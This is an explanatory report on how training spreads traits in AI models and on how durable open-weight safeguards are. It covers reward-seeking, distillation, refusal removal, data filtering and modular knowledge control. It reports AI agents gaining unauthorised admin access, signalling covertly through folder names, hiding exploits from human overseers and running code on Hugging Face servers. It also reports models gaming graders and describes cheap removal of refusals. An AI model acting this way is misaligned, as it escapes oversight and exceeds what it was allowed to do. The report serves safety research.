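A small change to training can have broad effects. OpenAI researchers added a modest share of conversations designed to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's wellbeing. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception and flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. This is encouraging for developers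 trying to instil good behaviour, but unintended lessons can spread in the same way.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

Much post-training now relies on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader, but not everything else that high-scoring attempts happen to have in common.

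Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Let *s* be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let *T* be the average of *s* over all the answers the model might give. Let *ω* be the factor by which one step of training changes an answer's probability. For any trait that can be read off the answer itself, the change in its average level is

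Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely as before. The share that follow the hint rises to 60%. It makes no difference to this result whether the grader was looking for hint-following or for something that tends to occur alongside it.

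The researchers tested the equation by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person", but the reward depended only on choosing the correct answer. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, following them was much better than guessing among four options. Models trained this way followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The model had only half a billion weights, so the experiment shows how the process works but not how strong it is in a frontier model.

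A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its developer intended. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They did not put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise that it was being tested.

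Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Further training made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

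Because the safety training was missing, these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI sold, but they do cast doubt on what a developer can learn from a good test result. The late version was honest when honesty appeared likely to score well, as it normally would in a test of honesty. In the same study, a copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with a carelessly designed grader could therefore add reward-seeking without meaning to.

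Varied training may make the problem worse. Reward-seeking, such as guessing what the grader wants, can earn rewards in every kind of task, while a narrower trick earns them only in the kind of task where it works. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simplified mathematical model, finds that with enough variety in training, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if it was very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, likewise predict that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Developers can hardly avoid variety, since they want models that are good at many things.

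The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example of where this leads. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* traces it to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks only the final answer, so cheating gets the same reward as an honest solution. A newspaper's account of the cause is weaker evidence than an experiment. In late June, without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, agents taking the company's cybersecurity tests gained administrator access to one of its internal code stores. They had no way to send each other messages, so they wrote them as the names of empty folders. About 1,200 agents joined in. They worked out how the system produced the answers to their tests, then spent days hiding this from any human who might disqualify them. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and by the next afternoon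 another was running code on its servers, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for either.

It is unclear how far bad habits learned in one setting spread to others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. It learned to cheat, but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It did help with the plot when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. The second result is more reassuring for everyday use, but an attacker who learned of such a weakness could present any request as a graded task.

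### Traits that pass from one model to another

Distillation can carry unwanted behaviour into a model that the original developer never touched. Companies that train a student model on a teacher's outputs usually filter out harmful data first. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether this filtering prevents the transfer.

The researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. This gave them a teacher model with a strong preference for deletion. They then had the teacher write 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or producing reports, and discarded every plan that used a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained a student model on the rest, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious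 file, in which it could delete the item or do something reversible like archiving it.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. Some of this increase came from the style of the training plans rather than the teacher's preference. The plans were short and decisive, and a student that learns to act immediately will sometimes delete things it might otherwise have investigated. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another student on plans of the same style from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. That student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

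They also built a test environment where the models could look around before acting and their actions took effect. The first student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the student with the cautious teacher and 6.4% for the untrained model. The researchers also used a second AI system to check the filtered data for destructive intent, but it removed only one plan out of 1,200 and did not prevent the transfer.

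The results varied a lot between training runs. In three runs of the main experiment, the students chose destruction first 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy things. Nobody knows exactly how the preference gets through, but the filter itself may leave a pattern in which kinds of plan remain.

The evidence that traits pass between models from different families is weak. This matters for the dispute over Chinese models, because a company that distils a rival's closed model is usually training a student of a different design. When the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, the student's average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and in one of the three runs it fell. Earlier research on text-only models found such transfer mainly between models with a common starting point. A company that shrinks an open-weight model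 into a smaller one from the same family has more reason to worry about inherited traits.

Distillation can transfer useful skills more readily than a developer's refusals. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), security researchers have suggested that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Z.ai acquired some of those models' skill without most of their tendency to refuse. This can happen because anyone building a training set from another model's answers can keep the helpful ones and drop the refusals.

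### Why a refusal can go while the knowledge stays

Teaching a model to refuse requests takes far less training than the pretraining that gives it knowledge, and mostly changes how it responds to requests it already understands. A small change to the weights can therefore suppress refusals while leaving in place any knowledge the developer did not filter out of the training data.

People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which harmless fine-tuning made a model more willing to produce harmful answers. A law firm that adapts a downloaded model to draft contracts could make it less cautious, and might not notice unless it tested for this.

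The more a model knows, the more dangerous capability its refusals hold back. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models from two open-weight families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. They call the difference in dangerous capability the safety gap, and found that it grew with model size on biochemical and cyber tasks. Removing the refusals from a very small model reveals little because the model has little dangerous knowledge. A developer that releases a larger model with the same refusal training is therefore relying more heavily on that training, even though it may be no harder to undo.

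For the same reason, ordinary safety tests understate the risk from open weights. CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because it tried to get past the model's refusals only with prompts and did not alter the weights.

### The cost and scale of removal

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original would not answer. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote code for stealing credit card details and answered a question about attacking a crowd with a toxic gas. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the report carried by the Irish Times, notes that AI laboratories have spent millions of dollars on these safeguards. Google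 replied that the removal of safeguards is a known technical challenge for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

Larger models take only a little more work to alter. The April 2026 *Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, which covered an earlier Moonshot model, reportedly reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% in about 10 hours, for under $500. Many individuals could afford that, and it is a trivial sum for a criminal business.

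Most people who want an altered model don't even need to do this, because someone else has already published one. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News. The creator of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The same person removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

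These figures measure availability better than misuse. The 13 million figure comes from someone with an interest in the program's popularity, one person may download many models, and many of the listed models are probably variations on the same few originals. The trend is still hard to dispute. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

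What people do with altered models is much less clear, because they run them on their own computers. NPR found anecdotes but no reliable totals. Some users said they generated pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Altered models also have legitimate users. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. A model that refuses these requests from everyone turns legitimate users away, so some of the demand for altered models comes from people whom developers would have been happy to help.

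### Damage to the altered model

One objection is that tampering with a model to remove its refusals also makes it less capable. If an altered copy gives confused or inaccurate answers, it is less useful to an attacker, so the original developer's limits still protect the public to some extent.

This is partly true of jailbreaks. When CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, the answers often became less detailed because the model had to follow a convoluted prompt while answering the question. Altering the weights avoids this difficulty because the user can then ask in plain language.

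Altering a model badly can damage it, but the damage is avoidable. Dang and colleagues found that training their teacher for too long degraded it, but their finished students scored 65.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.4% for the original model, and slightly higher than the original on school mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because those students had learned a bad habit rather than stopped refusing requests. More directly, Dombrowski and colleagues found that dangerous capabilities rose substantially in their altered models, which could not have happened if the alteration had destroyed the underlying skills.

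An attacker can also work around a moderate loss of capability. Someone with the weights can use the original model for the many steps of a crime that look innocent, such as tidying up code or translating a message, and the altered copy only for the steps the original refuses. A slightly damaged copy of this year's model may also still be more capable than an unaltered model from last year.

### Misuse of closed models

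Closed models can also be misused, as defenders of open weights point out. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make sexual images of children. On a given day, a carelessly safeguarded closed model could be more helpful to a criminal than a well-trained open-weight model.

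Closed and downloadable models differ more in what happens after someone gets past their safeguards. Hadley (2026), who directs the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can restrict it and see who is using it for what. Once Google learns of a jailbreak, it can block it for every user of its service. The attacker then has to find another, and each attempt may draw attention to the account. With a downloaded model, one success is enough, and the attacker can share the result with everyone else.

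Getting past a refusal by persisting also takes less effort with open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software in AISI's tests, but the testers only had to ask again.

Jailbreaks are a reason to doubt any claim that a closed model is safe, but they don't justify treating closed and open-weight releases as equivalent. How much the difference matters depends on whether the developer uses the control it keeps over a closed model. A company that keeps its weights private but ignores its usage logs gives up much of the advantage.

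The table shows what happens to a developer's choices when others copy the model's weights, alter them, or train a new model on the original's answers.

| What the developer chose | In an unaltered copy | In an altered copy | In a model distilled from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Stays | Mostly stays, and further training can add more | Passes on in part, through the answers |
| Skills, such as programming | Stay | Usually stay, though careless alteration can weaken them | Pass on in part, often the main purpose of distillation |
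| Refusals | Stay, but the user can try to get round them unobserved | Can largely disappear, at little cost | Depend on which answers the new developer keeps and on its own training |
| Political slant | Stays, and may differ between languages | Can stay when refusals go, but further training can change it | May pass on, though the evidence on inherited traits concerns other preferences |
| Monitoring | Ends, unless a company hosting the copy adds its own | Ends, with the same exception | Covers only the requests used to collect the answers |

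## Whether developers can build limits that last

A copy of a model that has been altered to stop refusing requests usually keeps its dangerous knowledge, so a developer who wants a lasting limit has to act on the knowledge itself. Researchers judge such a limit by its tamper resistance, which is how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo it. In the usual test, they fine-tune the model on the missing subject until it performs as well as a model without the limit. They measure the training this takes in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads, or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text.

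### Four ways to limit what a model knows

The simplest approach is data filtering, which keeps documents about a dangerous subject out of pretraining. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of just uncovering knowledge it already has.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Representation misdirection, one common method, changes the weights so that text about the dangerous subject sets off random activity inside the model, while its response to other text stays about the same. Another method, circuit breaking, makes the model's internal response to dangerous text less like the original. The model then answers questions about the dangerous subject badly, though its weights may still contain much of what it needs to answer them well.

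In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates tampering and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attacks fail, in the hope that real ones will fail too. Modular training instead steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model during pretraining, so that the developer can delete that part before publishing the rest.

Methods for adding limits to a finished model have a poor record. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack it, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. AISI says that dozens of training examples can undo current methods in minutes.

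An experiment in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) suggests why. The models had unlearned both hazardous biology and hacking, and fine-tuning them on biology also brought back their knowledge of hacking. The biology text could not have taught them about hacking, so that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data would create a longer-lasting limit. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The filtering was meant to remove knowledge of biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, which let the researchers publish their models.

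To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,500 scientific documents on the target subjects. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

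It was hard to measure whether a model lacked this knowledge, because a model can beat random guessing on the standard multiple-choice test without it. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test that never shows the model the options side by side.

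They compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with a form of training that simulates attacks on the model's internal activity. Before any tampering, the methods performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice test and filtering slightly better on the other.

The difference appeared when the researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the models with circuit breaking. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

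Filtering was less effective against attacks that directly manipulate the model's internal activity. These attacks worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the other test.

The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. However, they erred on the side of removing too much, and warn that this may have effects standard tests miss. The models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers did not train them to hold conversations, so the experiment cannot show how filtering affects a finished commercial product.

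A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but only until the researchers fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand the passage or know which of a hundred papers matters. A model that lacks virology knowledge may also be of little help in choosing or interpreting those papers. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested this properly on large models doing complex work.

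The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot next to several hundred, but the computing cost is small. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly six times its number of weights times the number of tokens. For 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights, that gives

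6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one attack in about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. This fits the experiment, in which four attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full attack takes about ten chip-hours, or $50. Pretraining used about 1,800 times as many tokens as a 10,000-step fine-tuning attack, so the attacker repeats roughly 0.05% of the developer's work.

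O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and that the extra steps cost very little. They think the training data may be the main obstacle. The calculation above assumes that the attacker already has 300 million tokens of suitable text, and the team that built the experiment's data reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the proxies they used.

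The calculation also leaves out the skill required and the failed attempts. Fine-tuning can go wrong in many ways, and an attacker who picks bad settings may have to start again several times. Even a successful attack in this experiment would only have produced a model that scores higher on a biology test, and building a working weapon takes much more than that.

The value of filtering therefore depends heavily on how easily someone can replace what the filter removed. If a short web search turns up the material, an attacker can collect it again or paste it into the prompt. Filtering should help most with knowledge scattered across thousands of documents, because a developer's web-scale data collection picks it up automatically but a novice would not know what to look for.

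### Later experiments

*Deep Ignorance* appears to be the largest published experiment of its kind on language models, but models with a hundred times as many weights are now available to download. Casper and colleagues cite research on a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which found that filtering its training data was ineffective. They suspect that results depend on how a developer filters the data. Developers rarely publish those details, so the finding is hard to interpret.

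Smaller experiments suggest that filtering affects larger models more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and phrases, which let them keep the harmless parts of a document. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

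As a side effect, filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but not at other sciences. Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model which knows nothing about a subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with the best filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions.

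The 7,000-fold figure overstates an attacker's handicap, though, because the attacker can train on medicine alone, while medicine is only a small part of the developer's data. Undoing Rathi and Radford's best filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing representation misdirection, which is a real improvement but far less than 7,000-fold.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second defence to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step made the model worse at predicting medical text. For the largest model, which had about a billion weights, matching an unfiltered model took 100,000 tokens of medical text with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the extra steps, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may become more useful as models grow.

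By the same formula, however, that twentyfold gain lengthens the attack on a single chip from about one and a half seconds to about half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute amounts are small and that every method they tested eventually failed.

Glarou and Jaggi's token counts are far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted medical text, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, which take longer to learn. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of tokens is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which test was used.

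Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. The data for these models is easy to get, developers usually publish the weights, and the models could help someone design a dangerous virus. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with larger effects in larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

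The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the proteins they had removed, which restored nearly all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. An attacker could get similar sequences from public databases, so the data obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hope for is largely missing here.

A model's resistance to tampering can depend on how its weights are scaled as well as on the information they contain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers rescaled some of the internal weights in a way designed to leave the models' answers unchanged, then ran a short fine-tuning attack. Under one rescaling, the filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher after the attack than it did without rescaling. Under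 another, the unfiltered model scored 17.3 points lower. An attacker who holds the weights can rescale them too, so a model that resisted one attack may be less resistant to a slightly different one.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives a developer a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the public version lacks, but training a second frontier model for it would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) as a way round this problem.

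GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology, both the shared weights and the virology module help predict the text. The module always learns from the result, but the shared weights learn from only some of it. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for some users or delete before publishing the weights.

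The team tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module could be kept or deleted, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering that subject out, with little loss in other subjects.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were poor, as they often are in real data. The researchers hid the subject labels on half the training text, so a filter let the unlabelled virology through. A model trained on the filtered text predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training. A model trained with GRAM did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Once a GRAM module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb related text even when that text is unlabelled.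 But 60% is still far from complete removal, at least by this measure, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language and science.

Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. Their attack used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that a larger attack would recover at least some of the knowledge. The results held in models of up to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with a module and those without it grew with size.

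*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same principle to a model with 32 billion weights. The experiment added modules to an already pretrained model, so it does not show whether developers could isolate knowledge during pretraining at that size. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models built from many specialised sub-networks (experts). The developer directs hazardous knowledge into certain experts, removes those experts from the public version and keeps the complete model for authorised users.

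This would suit a company that wants to publish weights and also sell vetted access to the full model. But no Claude model uses GRAM, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is not sure one ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive post-training.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like this. A model is unlikely to work out from cookery books and news reports which mutations help a particular virus spread through the air. Filtering seems to be much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because they require no special facts.

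Hacking depends far more on a general skill, understanding code. Suppose a program copies a user's message into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. A programmer trying to fix this flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it both have to notice it first. A developer could filter hacking manuals and published attacks out of the training data, but a model that understands code well could still find the flaw. Removing enough programming material to prevent that would ruin the model for programming, one of its most valuable uses.

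By their own measure, Roland and colleagues succeeded in removing cybersecurity knowledge from their model. They measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, which does not show that it had become worse at breaking into computer systems. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive work as one of the field's open questions.

The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found with supplied passages is probably also more serious for hacking than for biology. An attacker often has the target's software and can give it to the model, which then has most of the specific facts it needs. The model can also run an attack on a test copy, read the error message and try again. In biology, somebody has to do slow, difficult laboratory work between attempts.

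A developer might reasonably release a model trained on filtered biology data, with some confidence that the gap in its knowledge will hinder a novice. There is no comparable way to release a model that programs very well but cannot hack. To limit cyber risks, developers therefore have to rely mainly on deciding whether and when to release the weights.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. This is because fine-tuning uses the same process as the original training, so somebody with the weights and the right data can continue training where the developer stopped. The developer can slow this down but can't prevent it.

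*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has an interest in this conclusion because it develops GLM-5.2. The framework concedes that whoever does retrain a model can pass the result to many people, as already happens with models stripped of their refusals.

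Defenders of filtering training data can answer that missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove. A program can strip out refusals for someone who knows nothing about viruses, but it can't supply virology that the model never learned. Someone has to collect that material, and a person who can put together a good training set on making viruses more dangerous already has some of the expertise the model was supposed to provide. The hobbyists who publish uncensored models have little reason to go to that trouble.

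This answer is persuasive for lone attackers and for biology. It is much weaker against a government or a well-funded group, which could hire the experts and easily afford the computing. It also fails if a legitimate researcher retrains a filtered model for vaccine work and publishes the result. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

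The main disagreement is about how much it would cost to replace the missing data, which an experiment could measure. A developer would train two frontier-size models, identical except that one's training data had been filtered. Independent teams would then get the filtered model's weights and budgets of, say, $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million. They could use search tools and any form of tampering, but would have to gather their own training text without seeing the list of removed documents. The organisers would include salaries and failed attempts in the cost, as well as computing time.

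To judge the result, novices would have to plan and carry out safe laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones, because multiple-choice questions would not be enough. Some novices would use the restored model, some the unfiltered one and some only the internet. Vaccine researchers would also have to try the filtered model, to show how much the limit hinders legitimate users.

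If the $1,000 teams could make the filtered model perform as well as the unfiltered one, filtering would offer little protection against anyone determined. If only the $10 million teams could do so, a developer could publish the weights knowing that the limit would stop most individuals, at least until somebody shared a restored copy. The experiment would be expensive, and the organisers would have to guard the restored models closely. Smaller experiments on models of several sizes would cost much less and could show whether attacks become more expensive as models grow.

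## What it takes to build, copy or run a capable model

A capable model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or almost nothing, depending on how someone gets it. They can train one, distil one from somebody else's, download or steal finished weights, or pay to use a model that a company runs. The table gives rough requirements for late 2026.

| Route | Chips | Money | Skill and time | Who can manage it |
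|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model near the frontier | Hundreds to thousands of advanced chips | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars | A specialist team, for months | Large AI companies, well-funded startups, some governments |
| Distil another model | Few for a small student, as many as above for a new flagship | Little for one narrow skill, millions for broad improvement | Experienced engineers, for days to months | Many companies and research groups |
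| Download the largest open weights and run them | At least 20 | About $100 an hour to rent the chips | A competent engineer, for hours or days | Most companies, and organised criminals |
| Steal closed weights | None for the theft, then as for a download | The cost of the break-in | Expert hackers or a disloyal employee | Mainly capable states and insiders |
| Rent access | None | About $1 to $50 per million tokens of output | Almost none, for minutes | Anyone whose account the provider accepts |

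### The cost of training

In Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the list of what a thief would save by stealing a leading model includes a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 lands near the bottom of that range. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but it is divided into specialised parts called experts. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that it uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If nearly all the weights were in the experts, about 50 billion would be active for each token. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business with corporate customers, mentioned 20 trillion tokens as an example of a training set. At six operations per active weight per token, that makes

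6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4.2 million hours, which would cost $21 million at $5 an hour. The work would take nearly eight months on 750 such chips, or five weeks on 5,000.

That covers one successful run but leaves out failed runs, experiments, post-training and salaries, which make up most of the leading companies' spending. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). So a company can get close to the frontier on far less than the leaders spend, but it still needs far more than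 a university or a criminal gang could raise.

### Access and performance

Training to any given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what follows with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing for training. The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the training methods. Performance is then

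*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they reach new capabilities first and may stay ahead even while their old capabilities spread.

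Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by the same factor *r* every year. If it starts at *C*₀, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ.

If costs fall by two-thirds each year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four.

A factor of three a year is slightly lower than the examples Pilz and colleagues collected. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. More recent figures are scarce because developers now keep their methods secret. The best available comes from Moonshot, which puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a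 year earlier. That figure includes gains from better methods but not from cheaper chips, and one company's progress between two models may not match the industry's.

The exact rate is not crucial, because even a fast decline in training costs leaves most people waiting for years. If costs fall threefold a year, someone with $1 million would have to wait just over four years to train the equivalent of today's $100 million model, and someone with $10,000 would wait more than eight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Individuals get this performance much sooner because they can download models that companies have trained and published instead of training their own.

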